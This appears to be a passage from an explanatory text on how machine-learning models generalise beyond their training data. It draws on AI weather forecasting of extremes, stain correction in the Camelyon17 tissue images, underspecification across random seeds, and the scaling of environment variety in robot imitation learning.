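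Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four probabilistic AI models at thresholds further beyond the old record. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models generally kept their advantage over the physics-based forecasts for heat and cold, but the results for wind were mixed. The most extreme heat threshold was two standard deviations above the local record for the month, based on how much that month's maximum varied from year to year. At this threshold, WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than the physics-based forecasts over all cases, two days ahead. Most of this advantage came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based forecasts predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 cases exceeded the threshold, and on those WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse.

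These results undermine the claim that AI models in general cannot forecast beyond local records, but they do not measure the effect of missing data. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a new local record may resemble weather from other places in the training data, and that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere may not break any record. Record-breaking weather is also hard to forecast with physics-based models, which do not need past examples of it. On the heat records that Wessel and colleagues examined, the average of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts was typically off by 2.8 to 4.1 °C, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 °C for the AI models.

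Newer models forecast the positions of tropical cyclones better than their intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 41 storms from 2025. FGN gave better probabilistic forecasts of position than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for about 90% of the storms, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. Position may be easier to forecast because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. One reason for the low peak winds may be that ERA5, on which FGN first trained, also underestimates the strongest cyclone winds.

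A network can't learn a storm's correct intensity from data that understate it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. It forecast intensity better than a specialised regional model, despite using much coarser input. This fits the idea that the earlier training data lacked the right values, but comparing two whole forecasting systems does not isolate the database's contribution.

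### Tissue images from several hospitals

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to tell whether a small patch contains tumour. Hospitals stain tissue with the same two dyes but follow different procedures, so the colours differ between hospitals.

Aguilar and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on patches from three of the hospitals. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was about 0.998 on new patches from the three training hospitals and 0.754 on patches from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

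These two figures do not explain the drop. The new hospital's colours were unfamiliar, but its patients might also have had tumours that are harder to recognise. Changing the colours while leaving the tissue as it is can separate these possible causes.

A physical law makes this possible. If a layer of dye lets half of the red light through, twice as much dye lets a quarter through. The logarithm of the fraction of light transmitted is therefore proportional to the amount of dye, and the contributions of the two dyes add up. From an image, one can estimate each dye's colour and its amount at every point, then redraw the image with the same amounts but standard dye colours. Aguilar and colleagues took the standard colours from a single training patch and used no overall statistics from the new hospital.

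| Treatment of the images | AUC at the new hospital | Spread over five training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.754 | 0.059 |
| Stain correction | 0.984 | 0.001 |
| Standardising each colour channel in each image | 0.987 | 0.002 |
| The same random change of colours for every image | 0.631 | 0.074 |

Stain correction closed about 94% of the gap between the training hospitals and the new one. Harder tumours can't account for that part, because the tissue was the same before and after correction. The remaining gap could come from harder cases or from differences that the correction missed. The correction moved the new images' colours from 3.0 to 0.4 standard deviations away from those of the training images, so the network no longer had to extrapolate in colour. The earlier sine experiment was similar, in that the right inputs turned extrapolation into interpolation.

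Standardising each colour channel worked just as well as methods that model how dyes absorb light. The benefit came from adjusting each image by its own colours. Applying one fixed change to all images left the differences between hospitals in place and made results worse.

Suitable inputs sometimes restore only part of the lost performance. Aguilar and colleagues also trained a transformer to recognise protein-coding stretches of yeast DNA, then tested it on five other organisms. With a standard encoding of position, the AUC fell from 0.745 on yeast to 0.459 on the tuberculosis bacterium, slightly worse than guessing. Features based on the genetic code, such as its three-letter pattern, raised these figures to 0.962 and 0.750. The bacterium's DNA differs greatly from yeast's in chemical composition, which may explain the remaining gap.

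### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

The five Camelyon17 runs used the same architecture and the same training hospitals, but without correction their results at the new hospital varied widely, as the last column of the table shows. Tests at the training hospitals, where the AUC was nearly perfect, gave little basis for choosing among them.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently in use, and which one the procedure returns depends on factors unrelated to the task, such as the random initial weights.

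They introduce the idea with a simple epidemic model. At first, the daily growth rate of the number of infected people equals the number of new infections per infected person per day minus the share of infected people who recover each day. Rates of 0.3 and 0.2 give the same early growth as rates of 0.2 and 0.1, 10% a day, so both models fit the first weeks equally well. But at most 6% of the population is infected at once in the first model, compared with 15% in the second. Better measurements of early growth would not help to choose between them, but one good measurement of how long people stay infected would.

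The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of distorted image, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found a similar effect in networks that detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. Networks that performed almost equally well on photographs from familiar types of camera differed more on photographs from a type missing from the training data.

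Changing only the seed shows how much the training data and procedure leave undetermined. It doesn't show why average accuracy drops, which may be partly because the new cases are harder. A small spread between the copies doesn't prove they are accurate, since they can all share an error, as the networks in an ensemble often do. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models directly on the kinds of variation expected in use. For a hospital, this means holding out some images from other sites or cameras for the final choice of model, as well as a random share of the training images.

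### More robot data or more varied robot data

Researchers who collect their own robot data can vary its amount and its variety separately. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using more than 40,000 human demonstrations and over 15,000 test runs on real robots. They varied the numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations, and tested the resulting policies in new environments with new objects.

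Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same environments or with the same objects made little difference. Four people collected a varied data set in one afternoon, and policies trained on it for two tasks succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

Treating each environment as a sample can explain this. Suppose 5% of all rooms have a feature, such as a reflective table, that confuses the robot unless its training data include an example. The probability that eight randomly chosen rooms all lack the feature is 66%, however many demonstrations each room supplies. With 32 rooms, it falls to 19%. Similarly, the Camelyon17 network learned from a very large number of patches but only three hospitals, so it had only three examples of how a hospital stains tissue.

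This design separates variety from quantity, but it doesn't show whether the earlier data lacked variety in lighting, furniture or background, because a new room changes all three together. The test rooms were also of a broadly similar kind. If we treat rooms as draws from a distribution, a robot that succeeds in a new room has generalised within that distribution, which does not imply that it would succeed in a factory or outdoors.

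Robot data can also contain few of the states that follow a mistake, because demonstrations mostly show successful attempts. The same gap caused trouble for the simulated controllers in the previous section. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, address this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They run a trained model and record its failed attempts. A motion planner can then compute a recovery from a failure, and the corrected attempt is added to the training data. As with DAgger, the new samples lie in states that the learned model itself reaches.

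The method also trains a second action generator on the failed attempts. When the robot chooses a movement, the system steers it away from what this generator proposes, with a strength that depends on how much the proposals for success and failure differ. Zheng and colleagues report higher success rates than existing models on tasks both inside and outside the training domain. The complete method changes both the training data and how the robot chooses its actions, so measuring the value of the corrected failures alone would require a separate test. This test would add them to the training data of an otherwise unchanged model and compare the result with adding the same number of ordinary demonstrations.
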